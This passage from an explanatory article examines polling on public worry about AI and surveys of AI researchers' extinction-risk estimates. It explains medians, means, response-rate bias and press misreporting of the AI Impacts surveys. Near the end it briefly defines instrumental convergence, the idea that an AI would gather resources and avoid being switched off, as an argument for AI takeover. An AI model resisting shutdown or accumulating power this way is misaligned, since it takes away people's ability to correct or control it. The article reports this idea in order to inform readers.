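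A panel, in which pollsters interview the same people repeatedly, would work better. Pollsters can compare each person's answers over time, so chance differences between samples matter much less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked its American panel about AI in February and March and again in June and July, with about 1,300 people each time. If Annenberg runs a third wave and asks who followed the September news, it could check whether those people were already more worried in the spring.

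In Britain, the polling firm Opinium asked people how the warnings had affected their use of AI. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of them, as did about a third of people aged 18 to 34. Most of these had cut down rather than stopped. Priya Minhas of Opinium told LBC that the warnings were changing behaviour as well as attitudes. That is possible, but people are poor judges of why they do things, and someone who had lost interest in chatbots might cite the warnings because a pollster suggested them and they sounded like a better reason. AI companies could check the claim against their British usage figures for September.

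### What AI researchers expect

The Wall Street Journal could have used surveys of AI researchers to check its claim that only a fringe of experts expects extinction. For the best-known survey, in October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, about 15 percent of those it reached. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 14.4 percent in the version of the question that covered the next 100 years. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more.

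Different figures can accurately describe the same group of people. Suppose ten researchers give these estimates, in percent: 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80. An editor could choose among several accurate headlines.

| Headline | What it uses |
|---|---|
| "Experts put risk of extinction at 5 percent" | The median, halfway down the list |
| "Experts put risk of extinction at 14 percent" | The mean, which the 80 pulls up |
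| "Four in ten experts see at least a 10 percent chance" | The upper tail |
| "One in ten experts expects AI to wipe us out" | The single highest answer |
| "Most experts think extinction very unlikely" | The six answers of 5 or below |

The word "fringe" would suit the researcher who answered 80, but not Hubinger, whose "more than 10 percent" is close to what a large minority of researchers said in 2023. However, his estimate was for the next decade, and the same number is much more alarming over ten years than over a hundred.

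A March 2023 New York Times essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors overstated the results of a 2022 survey by AI Impacts. They wrote that half of more than 700 academics and researchers had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad from AI at 10 percent or more. The survey did receive 738 replies, from about 17 percent of the people contacted, but only 162 respondents answered the question that produced the 10 percent median, which asked about humans failing to control AI. The median for the more general wording was 5 percent.

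A response rate of 15 to 17 percent could bias the results, since researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. In the worst case, if every researcher who ignored the 2023 invitation would have given a chance below 10 percent, the share giving at least 10 percent would be 15 percent of 38 to 51 percent, or about 6 to 8 percent. The true share is probably much higher, because many people ignore surveys when they are busy. Some reports on expert opinion give readers less information. The subtitle of *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) begins "Experts Call for Radical Change", which doesn't indicate how many experts.

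The researchers also gave their 2023 answers before AI agents could do a day's work or break into another company's servers, and they may give higher or lower numbers now.

A researcher who publishes on AI is not necessarily an expert on whether it could kill everyone, as Bender complained about the September coverage. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal will have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This is one of the main arguments for expecting an AI takeover, so a reporter who asks an AI researcher about extinction may well be talking to someone who has never heard the term, though some of those researchers surely know the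 idea under another name.
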